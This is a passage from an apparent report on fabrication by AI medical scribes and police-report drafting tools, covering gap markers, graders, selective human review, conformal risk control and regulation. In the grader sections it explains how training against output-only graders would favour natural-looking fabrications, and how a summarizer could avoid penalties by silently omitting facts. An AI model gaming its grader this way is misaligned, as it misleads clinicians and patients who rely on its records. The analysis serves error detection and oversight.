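The cost μ of a false marker discourages the model from marking everything that is slightly difficult. Suppose the model always gets the word right when it is audible, and let *g* be the probability that it isn't. Writing the word earns (1 − *g*) − λ*g* on average, and the marker earns *g* − μ(1 − *g*). The marker is better when

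*g* > (1 + μ) / (2 + λ + μ)

With λ = 9 and μ = 1, the model should mark a gap when *g*, the chance that there is one, is above 17%. If a false marker is penalized as heavily as a fabrication, the threshold rises to 50%. When the door slams over "penicillin", *g* is close to 1, so the model should write the marker even though the context makes the word 95% likely.

The training material needs gaps in known places. A developer can take clear recordings with verified transcripts, cover some words with noise and replace those words in the answer key with "[inaudible]". Leaving the original words in the key would reward the model for guessing, as in the HotpotQA experiments. The noises should vary and include real sounds such as doors and coughs, or the model may learn to recognise only one artificial sound.

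Some words are only partly audible. A developer could play clips of these words to several people who haven't seen the transcript, and put a marker in the key if most of them can't make out the word. The listeners shouldn't hear too much of the sentence first, or they may fill in the word from context as the recogniser does.

The proportion of gaps in the training data matters too. Suppose a muffled sound is ten times as common over inaudible words as over audible ones. If 30% of the training words are inaudible, a muffled word has an 81% chance of being inaudible. If only 1% of words in real consultations are inaudible, the chance is about 9%, which is below the 17% threshold. A model trained on the first mix would therefore mark many words as inaudible when it could have transcribed them. The developer can train on a more realistic mix, or adjust the model afterwards on recordings from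 the clinics that will use it.

For summaries, the grader should score each fact separately. If one error makes a whole note count as wrong, a note with two invented facts scores no worse than a note with one. The grader also has to look for facts that are missing without a marker, since a summarizer that loses points for inventing facts can avoid the penalty by leaving facts out, such as a patient's allergies. And it should check that any marker in the transcript also appears in the summary.

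### Graders who see only the output

Training a model to admit what it could not hear would fail if the grader did not have the recording. Developers often ask people or language models which of two outputs is better. If one note says "Allergies: aspirin" and the other says "Allergies: answer inaudible", the first looks more complete, and the grader could not tell from the notes that it is false.

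If such a grader accepts 98% of plausible fabrications, then under the error penalty of λ = 9 an invented entry scores 0.98 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.8 points on average, while a blank scores 0. Even with a penalty of 40, an invented entry would still average 0.18 points. The penalty only applies to fabrications that the grader notices, so training would favour the ones that look most natural. The result could be worse than no training, because training would first remove the clumsy inventions that a reader might have spotted.

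A grader that reads only an AI transcript would likewise reward the summarizer for repeating the recogniser's guesses.

Graders can also be too strict. If a grader wrongly rejects a share *r* of right answers, answering scores better on average than leaving a blank only when *p*(1 − *r*) is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 and *r* = 10%, even an answer that is certainly right scores no better on average than a blank, so a model that is ever unsure scores best by leaving everything blank. Programs that look for an exact match can easily reject right answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that exact matching had marked as errors and found that 40 were right. The sample wasn't random, so the usual rate may be much lower, but a scribe's grader would still need to accept different wordings of the same fact before its developer set a high penalty.

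Paying people to listen to every recording used in training would be too expensive. Planted gaps make this unnecessary, because the program that adds the noise records which words it covered and can score the model's markers for words it could not hear.

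## How should limited review time be divided?

Even a well-trained AI system will fabricate some of its output, and few organizations can pay people to compare every output with its source. In selective review, software ranks the outputs by risk, a person who has the source checks the riskiest, and the organization releases the rest unchecked. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to decide, given how harmful an error would be compared with declining.

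### A hundred thousand notes

Suppose a group of hospitals produces 100,000 notes, and 2,000 of them contain one fabrication each. A detector flags 70% of the faulty notes and 5% of the 98,000 clean ones. That makes 1,400 correct alerts and 4,900 false alarms, so reviewers have 6,300 notes to open. The result depends heavily on how well they check them:

| Fabrications | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch a third |
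|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,120 | about 470 |
| Missed in flagged notes | 280 | about 930 |
| Never opened | 600 | 600 |
| Left in the records | 880 | about 1,530 |

A random sample of 6,300 notes would contain only 126 fabrications, so the detector is well worth having. But reviewers who catch a third of the fabrications they see, as the physicians did with faulty message drafts, would remove only about 670 of the 2,000 even with a perfect detector. If having the recordings let these reviewers catch 80%, the hospitals would gain more from providing them than from buying a better detector.

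Vendors who report only the detector's accuracy leave out the mistakes human reviewers make. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as part of the system under evaluation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes reporting how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change output that was already right, but the paper is theoretical and measures neither rate.

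### Reading a risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of outputs that an organization releases without review, and risk is the share of those released outputs that are faulty. In the hospitals' case, coverage is 93.7% and risk is 600 out of 93,700, or 0.64%. A stricter threshold would lower both. A risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. Some points on the hospitals' curve might be:

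| Recall | False alarms | Coverage | Risk | Fabrications per 100 extra notes opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | n/a | 100% | 2.00% | n/a |
| 40% | 1% | 98.2% | 1.22% | 45 |
| 70% | 5% | 93.7% | 0.64% | 13 |
| 90% | 25% | 73.7% | 0.27% | 2 |
| 97% | 60% | 39.3% | 0.15% | 0.4 |

At full coverage, the risk equals the prevalence. The curve stays flat at 2% if the detector is useless, and drops steeply as soon as reviewers start opening notes if it is good. The last column shows when to stop. Going from 70% to 90% recall means opening 20,000 more notes to reach 400 more fabrications, which is no better than opening notes at random. Reviewers who catch 80% of the fabrications in the notes they open would open about 62 of these additional notes for each fabrication they removed.

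Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, report measured points on such a curve. Their system drafts database records from scanned Bangladeshi land registers, and the country's government now uses it. About 87% of index pages were entirely correct. When the researchers kept only pages on which the model gave every token of every value a probability of at least 99%, 2,702 pages remained (52.8% coverage), and 19 of them contained an error.

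Those pages still get a quick check against the scan before release. The other pages get a full check, and a second person approves every record. In a small trial with four operators, this process was about three times as fast as typing the pages by hand, with no loss of accuracy.

How much AI output an organization can safely release without review depends on how well its signals identify errors. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, using a model's own confidence signals meant that only 0.1–7% of fields could be approved automatically if no more than 10% of the approved values were allowed to be wrong. Combining several signals raised this to 39–71%.

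Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that lowering an error rate from μ to a target α requires withholding at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the outputs, however good the signal is. To get from 2% to 0.64%, the hospitals would have to withhold about 1,370 notes even with a perfect detector, and their detector withholds 6,300.

The formula gives a much higher minimum for the invoices in Kumar (2026), *Beyond Logprobs*, where an AI model got about 27% of the fields wrong. Among the fields with the highest combined confidence score, 99.1% were right. To reach that accuracy, any system would have to withhold at least 26% of the fields.

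### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold usually does slightly worse on new data than on the data used to choose it. Munim and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which 99% of the accepted pages were right in one set of villages. In other villages, 98.7% of the pages accepted at that threshold were right.

Conformal risk control builds in an allowance for this. The hospitals would first draw a random calibration set of *n* notes and have auditors compare them with the recordings. For each threshold, they would count the *k* fabrications in that set that the detector lets through. They would then use the threshold that sends the fewest notes to review while keeping

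(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next note contains a fabrication and gets through. The formula is a special case of the one in Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), *Conformal Risk Control*.

Suppose the hospitals label 2,000 notes and set α at 0.7%. If about 40 contain a fabrication, a detector with 70% recall would miss 12. The threshold passes because (12 + 1)/(2,000 + 1) is 0.65%, which is below α. It would still pass with 13 missed notes but not with 14. With fewer than 142 labelled notes, no threshold could pass, and the hospitals would have to review everything.

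The method guarantees at most a 0.7% chance that the next note is both faulty and released, averaged over all the calibration sets the hospitals might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too lax. The guarantee also covers only errors that the auditors can find. If they catch 80% of fabrications, the real limit is closer to 0.9%.

The 0.7% is a share of all notes, including those reviewers open. For released notes alone, Kotte uses a statistical upper limit on the error rate. In the example, 12 fabrications among 1,874 released notes give a 95% upper limit of about 1%. If the hospitals had fixed the threshold in advance, they could therefore promise an error rate of at most about 1% among released notes, but not 0.7%.

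### New microphones, models and patients

The guarantee assumes that the calibration notes and the new notes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new microphone can break this assumption without anyone noticing. Suppose it doubles the prevalence of fabrications to 4% and cuts the detector's recall to 40%. The detector then flags 6.4% of notes instead of 6.3%, so the reviewers' workload looks normal. But the share of notes that are faulty and released has risen from 0.6% to 2.4%.

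A change in the mix of patients is easier to handle. If visits with an interpreter become more common, the hospitals can give more weight to calibration notes from those visits. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee, as long as notes from each kind of visit are as error-prone as before. A new version of the scribe may make different errors, so the hospitals would need new labels.

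Even when the guarantee holds overall, it can fail for a particular group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold to keep errors on multiple-choice questions under 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group prevented this on one benchmark, but lowered the share of questions the models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. Separate thresholds are also harder to set for small groups, because each group needs its own calibration data.

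Accuracy was also uneven in the land records. On average, 99.3% of the accepted pages were correct, but the share was below 99% in 5 of the 15 test villages and 96% in the worst. Three of those five villages had fewer than 60 accepted pages, so chance may explain part of the variation. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the accepted pages.

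Updating the threshold continually can help if conditions change slowly. In Kotte's tests of change over time, fixed thresholds missed the error target in 60% of cases and updated ones in 4%. But when Kotte moved thresholds to a different dataset, on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, both kinds failed in 14 of 16 cases. Updating also requires knowing whether released outputs were right, so a hospital would have to keep auditing some of them.

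Sometimes people can foresee a new kind of case and have humans handle it instead of software. *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes how the agency turns employers' accounts of workplace injuries into standard codes. Software assigns a code only if its confidence is above a threshold. By 2019 it was assigning about 85% of codes. For 2020, the agency sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders. After the agency trained the software on those cases, the software's share rose to about 92%, then fell to 81% when a new classification system took effect in 2023.

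### What alerts, samples and planted errors each measure

Suppose the hospitals' reviewers report removing 470 fabrications. The detector may have flagged 1,400 fabrications, of which the reviewers caught a third, or about 590, of which they caught 80%. The hospitals can't tell which from the alerts, but they could find out by planting 100 errors among the flagged notes. The reviewers would find about 33 of them in the first case and 80 in the second.

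The hospitals can't learn about the 600 fabrications that the detector missed by planting errors in flagged notes, because no reviewer opens the unflagged ones. To estimate how many were missed, the hospitals need an elusion test, in which auditors check a random sample of the unflagged notes. A sample of 1,000 should contain about six fabrications. If the auditors find six, the 95% confidence interval for the number of fabrications in all 93,700 unflagged notes runs from about 200 to 1,200. But the audit would correct only those six notes, so it can't replace reviewing the alerts.

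The auditors may also miss some of the six fabrications. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra findings may be false alarms. If all of them were real, and the hospitals' auditors missed the same proportion of errors as the clinicians did, the auditors would find one or two of the six.

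Testing a checker on planted errors can also be misleading. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of ambient scribe notes, found that an automated checker had lower recall on misplaced text in notes from ordinary use than on planted errors. In the ordinary notes, it caught 13% of the labelled errors, and only 24% of its alerts were correct.

### When the same noise defeats every check

The hospitals' detector misses 30% of fabrications, and the better reviewers miss 20% of those it flags. Together they miss 44%, or 880 of 2,000, because the reviewers never see the notes that the detector passes. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 6%, but that calculation is correct only if every check covers every note and the misses are unrelated, as with two human readers.

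Suppose the hospitals run two automated checks on every note, and each misses 30% of fabrications. If the misses were independent, 9% of the 2,000 fabrications, or 180, would get past both. But if a quarter of the fabrications come from very noisy audio, each check might miss 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each would still miss 30% overall, but 21% of the fabrications, or 420, would get past both. Adding a third check with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 370, compared with 54 if all three missed independently.

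Kumar describes this problem in documents, where a model can transcribe an unreadable patch wrongly but with high confidence. His system therefore reads each invoice with two prompts. The first asks for each field in turn, which tends to invent values for missing fields. The second asks the model to list what it finds on the page, which tends to miss inconspicuous fields. A value that only the first prompt produces is suspect. The system also measures image sharpness and the confidence of separate text-recognition software. That software's signals predicted errors slightly better than the language model's token probabilities.

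A scribe could likewise measure noise directly and send every allergy answer from a noisy stretch of audio to a person, regardless of the other checks' results. If that person can't hear the answer either, the right correction is "[inaudible]".

### Giving serious errors more weight

Reviewers should rank notes by expected harm as well as by risk, because an invented allergy matters more than an invented holiday destination. Suppose 200 of the hospitals' 2,000 fabrications are invented allergies or drugs, and the hospitals count each as 50 times as harmful as any other fabrication. Suppose also that 5,000 notes list a new allergy or drug, including the 200 with invented ones. The detector leaves about 4,600 of the 5,000 unflagged, and 60 of the unflagged notes contain an invented allergy or drug.

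If reviewers checked only that line in all 4,600 notes, they would remove 48 of the 60, which would prevent as much harm as removing 2,400 ordinary fabrications. Checking the same number of randomly chosen unflagged notes would remove about 24 fabrications of all kinds, equal in harm to about 140 ordinary ones. It would also take longer, because reviewers would have to check whole notes. Conformal risk control can limit expected harm in the same way, but the 1 added to *k* becomes 50, the largest possible harm, so the hospitals would need far more calibration notes.

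In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each output by multiplying its risk of error, how easily a reviewer could fix it and the harm it could do, then dividing by the effort of reviewing it. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, of which only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking by risk alone caught about as many wrong answers as ranking by the score, but only about 43 of those could be repaired from the evidence, compared with 102 for the score. No people took part in the test, and fixed rules decided which answers were repairable.

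The new ranking achieved this gain but left more harm unreviewed, because some of the worst errors were hard to repair. It also left 78% of unsupported additions unreviewed. A hospital that used such a score for fabrications should count replacing an invented allergy with a gap marker as a repair, even if nobody can recover the patient's answer.

### Routing in a cancer registry

American cancer registries have used selective review for years. SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a manual for the National Cancer Institute's registry network, describes software that codes tumour site and type from pathology reports. If the software's confidence is high for the whole report, it enters the codes without review. If its confidence is high only for each field separately, it enters most of the codes but sends a random sample to staff, 10% according to a flow chart in SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools*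 (2023). Staff code the remaining reports.

Registries can also require staff to code certain combinations of site and tumour type themselves, whatever the software's confidence level. Staff see up to three suggested codes for each field, and the manual warns that the scores beside them aren't probabilities and that all the suggestions may be wrong.

Hanson (2024) reported in a presentation that the software coded about 32% of reports, or roughly 270,000, with over 98% accuracy. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023), which helped develop it, reported that it saves 46,000 hours of work a year. The software's errors are mostly misclassifications rather than fabrications, but the routing would work the same way for a scribe. The software also discards reports it considers unrelated to a reportable cancer, so reviewing a random sample of those would be useful too.

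Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a 10-week pilot with a quality assurance feedback loop, which the American health system ran before introducing its AI scribe across all its regions. Such feedback can improve a product, but a clinician can't use it to decide which of today's notes to review.

### After someone finds a fabrication

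By the time someone notices an invented aspirin allergy in a note, it may also be in the patient's coded allergy list, a referral letter and the summary of a later visit. Deleting it from the original note doesn't remove it from these other records, and the next AI summary may copy it back from one of them.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested whether language models copy unsupported diagnoses from medical records into summaries. The test added possible diagnoses, meant to be unsupported, to older hospital records and had models summarize them. Some of these diagnoses appeared in the summaries, and standard measures of summary quality didn't reveal it. A clinician identified ten such cases, all still worded as possibilities. The clinician also judged that only 14 of 24 added diagnoses were unsupported, so the test material was imperfect.

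If each entry links to its source, the hospital can use those links to trace everything that depends on the wrong word. Otherwise, staff have to search the patient's later records by meaning as well as by wording, because a summary may have turned "allergies: aspirin" into "cannot take aspirin". They should correct each copy with a dated note that explains the mistake, so that a doctor who has already withheld aspirin can see why the entry changed. They also need to tell any outside clinic that received the letter.

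The cause may have affected other patients. Suppose 300 of the 1,120 fabrications that the better reviewers removed came from one clinic with 4,000 notes. If the detector and reviewers work as well there as elsewhere, the clinic had about 540 fabrications, and about 160 are still in its roughly 3,450 unflagged notes. Nearly 5% of those notes contain a fabrication, compared with about 0.5% at the other clinics, so reviewers should open them next. If a faulty microphone is the cause, the detector has probably missed even more, and the hospitals should check the clinic's other notes for as long as the recordings exist.

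## What do laws, regulators and buyers require?

Few rules require an organization to compare AI output with its source. Most require something easier, such as a test before purchase, a label on the text or a signature, and some of these would not reveal a fabrication such as an invented aspirin allergy.

### Testing before purchase

In 2025 Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy an AI scribe. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, examines how it chose them. Each bidder received the same two simulated recordings of consultations and sent back the notes its scribe produced. Medical professionals then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. All 20 approved vendors had faults:

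| Fault in the notes | Vendors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Key details about mental health missing from at least one note | 17 |
| Such details missing from both notes | 6 |

Some notes included therapy referrals or blood test orders that nobody had mentioned on the recordings. Others contained the phrase "no masses found" or listed the patient as having anxiety, though nobody had discussed masses or anxiety. The evaluators caught these plausible entries because they knew what the recordings contained.

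The results hardly affected who won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, and the approved vendors averaged 12 of those 20. A presence in Ontario was worth 159 points. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any criterion, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

Two recordings were also too few to tell good scribes from bad ones. A scribe that fabricates something in a quarter of its notes has a 56% chance of producing two notes with no fabrications, and 11 of the 20 vendors (55%) did so. The results are therefore about what one would expect if all 20 vendors' scribes fabricated at that same rate.

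The vendors processed the recordings themselves and signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. Supply Ontario didn't require a live demonstration. The Auditor General warns that a vendor could have processed a recording several times. Presumably, it would then have submitted the best note. With three tries, the same scribe would produce at least one note without a fabrication 98% of the time. The audit doesn't report that any vendor did this.

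Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use AI scribes and study health technology, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario's bigger failure, overlooked in the headlines about hallucinations, was relying on what vendors said about themselves. Only nine of the 20 vendors had supplied independent security audits. Journalists later found that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who don't exist. Raza and Spithoff are mainly concerned with security and privacy, but the accuracy test had the same weakness because the vendors produced the evidence.

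Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. The findings apply to products available up to summer 2025, according to C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), and current versions may do better. Canada Health Infoway's later national programme did include vendor testing and live demonstrations.

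The Auditor General cites England as an example of stricter rules, but England also relies heavily on vendors' own statements. NHS England first issued its guidance on scribes in April 2025. The second version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, directs hospitals and clinics to a registry in which suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that the suppliers' paperwork is complete and doesn't endorse any of them. It advises buyers to ask for evidence on rates of errors and omissions, and suggests asking whether the software removes long silences, which matters because Whisper often invents text during them.

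The registry requires suppliers to register with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, as makers of at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device (*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). The two statements are hard to reconcile. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, newer MHRA guidance confirms that a scribe counts as a device if its maker intends it to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions. A vendor that markets its scribe only for writing notes may therefore face fewer checks, although an allergy it invents can affect treatment just as much.

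### Keeping the source or the first draft

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells software called Draft One that turns their audio into a draft police report for the officer to edit. In July 2025, the digital rights group EFF reported that Draft One didn't save these drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without the original draft, nobody could show whether the officer or the software had written a false statement in a report.

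California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report (AGORA, *California SB 524*). They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage went into the report. An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. According to KVPR (2025), the police union PORAC objected that this would burden short-staffed forces and expose them to broad liability, and it called the final version an improvement.

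Axon announced a way to keep drafts, starting in December 2025. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the feature is available only in the United States and is off by default. It saves the software's first draft but none of the officer's later edits. An agency can set the software to delete each draft along with the footage it came from. Axon warns against this setting if reports must be kept longer than the footage, and a Californian agency that ignored the warning could break the law.

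A saved draft might say that a man threatened an officer. The draft shows that the sentence was there before the officer edited the text, but only the footage can show whether the man made the threat. SB 524 requires the agency to record which footage it used, but doesn't say how long to keep the footage.

Officers can dictate or type extra details before Draft One writes the draft. The software includes these details without saving the officer's words, and the audit trail shows only that the officer added something. If the draft mentions a threat that isn't in the footage, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the software invented it or the officer supplied it. Saving the officer's input along with the draft would let the reviewer check.

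### Labelling machine-written text

SB 524 also requires each report to name the AI program and state that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) tells clinicians to label records that AI helped create. In the European Union, the AI Act's requirement that AI providers mark AI-generated content was recently postponed to December 2, 2026, by an amendment, according to the law firm VdA. The Act exempts software that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change its input, and some scribe vendors may argue that this exemption covers them.

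A label on a whole document doesn't show which sentences are invented, but a judge or doctor who reads it learns that there may be a recording or first draft worth asking for. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by the California State Senate, said police narratives too often "become the default truth".

Labels also let auditors draw a sample of AI output. When EFF asked police departments for reports written with Axon's Draft One, the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, searched for its standard disclosure and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they couldn't produce a list, though Axon's software can now list its own use. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses police narratives written with AI, but it can do so reliably only if it knows which narratives those are.

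### Human sign-off

Ontario relies on practitioners to review AI scribe notes for errors. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors with digital tools, issued guidelines for this review, but the approved scribes didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had done it. The Auditor General recommended making this confirmation mandatory. Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether future purchases could include it.

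NHS England tells organizations to ensure that users review and approve an AI scribe's output before anyone acts on it. The Australian commission warns that scribes can "fabricate diagnosis" and that clinicians are prone to automation bias, yet its main remedy is also for clinicians to review every output, ideally at the end of the consultation. Reviewing then helps because the clinician's memory is fresh. But approval only shows that someone accepted the note, and physicians who reviewed AI drafts in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty ones.

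SB 524 requires the officer to sign a statement that the facts in the report are true. Draft One's default statement describes the report as an accurate representation of the officer's "recollection", so an officer can sign it without replaying anything. The software shows the transcript beside the draft. Officers in a newly created user role can generate drafts from the transcript, but they can't play the footage unless an administrator allows it. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the software prompts them for a signature.

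Agencies can turn on two further checks. One plants absurd sentences in the draft, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. An officer can pass the first by skimming and the second by moving words around, since that counts as a change. Neither check requires the officer to compare the draft with the footage. The May 2026 edition of Axon's guide still describes both as optional.

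Draft One's gap markers are more useful against fabrication. When the audio lacks necessary information, the software sometimes writes a bracketed "INSERT" statement, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. EFF points out that the officer can simply delete the statement instead of filling it in. The markers would be even more useful if the officer could replace them with "not known" and keep that in the final report.

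Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes developers partly responsible for human oversight. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limitations, staying aware of automation bias and overriding the output when necessary. The article doesn't expressly require access to the source, though a regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can oversee transcription effectively without the recording. No one has to comply with the article yet.

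The law firm Cooley describes an amending law, in effect since July 27, 2026, that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, including law enforcement. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary scribe or transcription tool may fall outside both groups.

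In British social work, the person who approves the text carries nearly all the responsibility. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities for a study published in February 2026. According to an extract on the Probation Institute's website, they took full responsibility for the output of AI transcription tools but disagreed widely about how reliable the tools were and what human review meant. A manager who sees two approved records therefore can't assume that the social workers checked them equally well.

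### Monitoring in use

NHS England asks organizations to audit clinical documentation continually and to collect their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer. This duty is the most likely to uncover unnoticed fabrications after purchase, provided the auditors have the recordings. The guidance suggests asking suppliers how long they keep audio and transcripts, but sets no minimum. NHS England's model wording for patients says the recording will be deleted as soon as the clinician has checked the note. A hospital that follows both documents may therefore have nothing to check its notes against, or only a transcript that contains the same fabrication.

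The Australian commission recommends that clinicians write down good and bad experiences with a scribe, discuss them with colleagues and report harm or near misses. These steps could reveal that a scribe often confuses two drugs, but they would miss any fabrication that looked right to the clinician who signed the note.

Organizations often measure whether users like the software and how much time it saves. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that local authorities' evaluations of transcription tools focused on efficiency, and it called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Social workers were enthusiastic about the tools, which may well save time.

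Canada Health Infoway's AI scribe programme has covered more than 11.5 million patient visits. In its independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians said the scribe was valuable to their practice and about 80% reported a much lower mental load. These results are good reasons to keep using scribes, but they don't show how many notes contain something nobody said.

### Privacy or proof

The strongest argument for deleting recordings is that a stolen or leaked recording can do irreversible harm. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Such accidents could expose far more if recordings were kept for years. Patients may also say less if they know a clinic will store their voice.

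Data protection law also favours deletion, because British and EU rules bar organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. NHS England's privacy guidance, developed with the British data protection regulator, doesn't require explicit consent for a scribe used in a patient's own care, but does require openness about it (Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026)). Keeping the audio to test software is a different purpose, so a hospital would have to justify it separately. In Australia, the safety commission tells clinicians to delete the data if a patient withdraws consent.

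Stored recordings also bring legal and administrative work. The Victorian Department of Health (2026) notes that the Australian state's laws on freedom of information and surveillance devices apply to scribes. NHS England tells buyers to plan for the cost of storage and of answering people who request their own data. Avoiding this work and expense mostly benefits the organization. So does avoiding the "disclosure headaches" Axon describes, since the police normally have the footage anyway and a saved draft reveals little more about the people recorded.

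Data protection is also part of the argument for keeping recordings, since the same British and EU rules require personal data to be accurate and let people have errors corrected. An invented allergy can stay in a patient's file for decades after the clinic deletes the recording, the only evidence against it. The recording can also protect the clinician if a patient wrongly denies having said something.

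A clinic can limit which recordings it keeps, or how long it keeps them. The clinics with 20,000 visits a month could keep a random 3% for audit (about 600 recordings), or they could keep every recording for two weeks, which would mean storing about 9,300 at any time. The random sample would give the clinics an error rate, but it would seldom include the recording a particular patient needs. Keeping every recording for two weeks would give patients time to read their notes and dispute them, so any patient who read the note in time could prove that they never mentioned aspirin.
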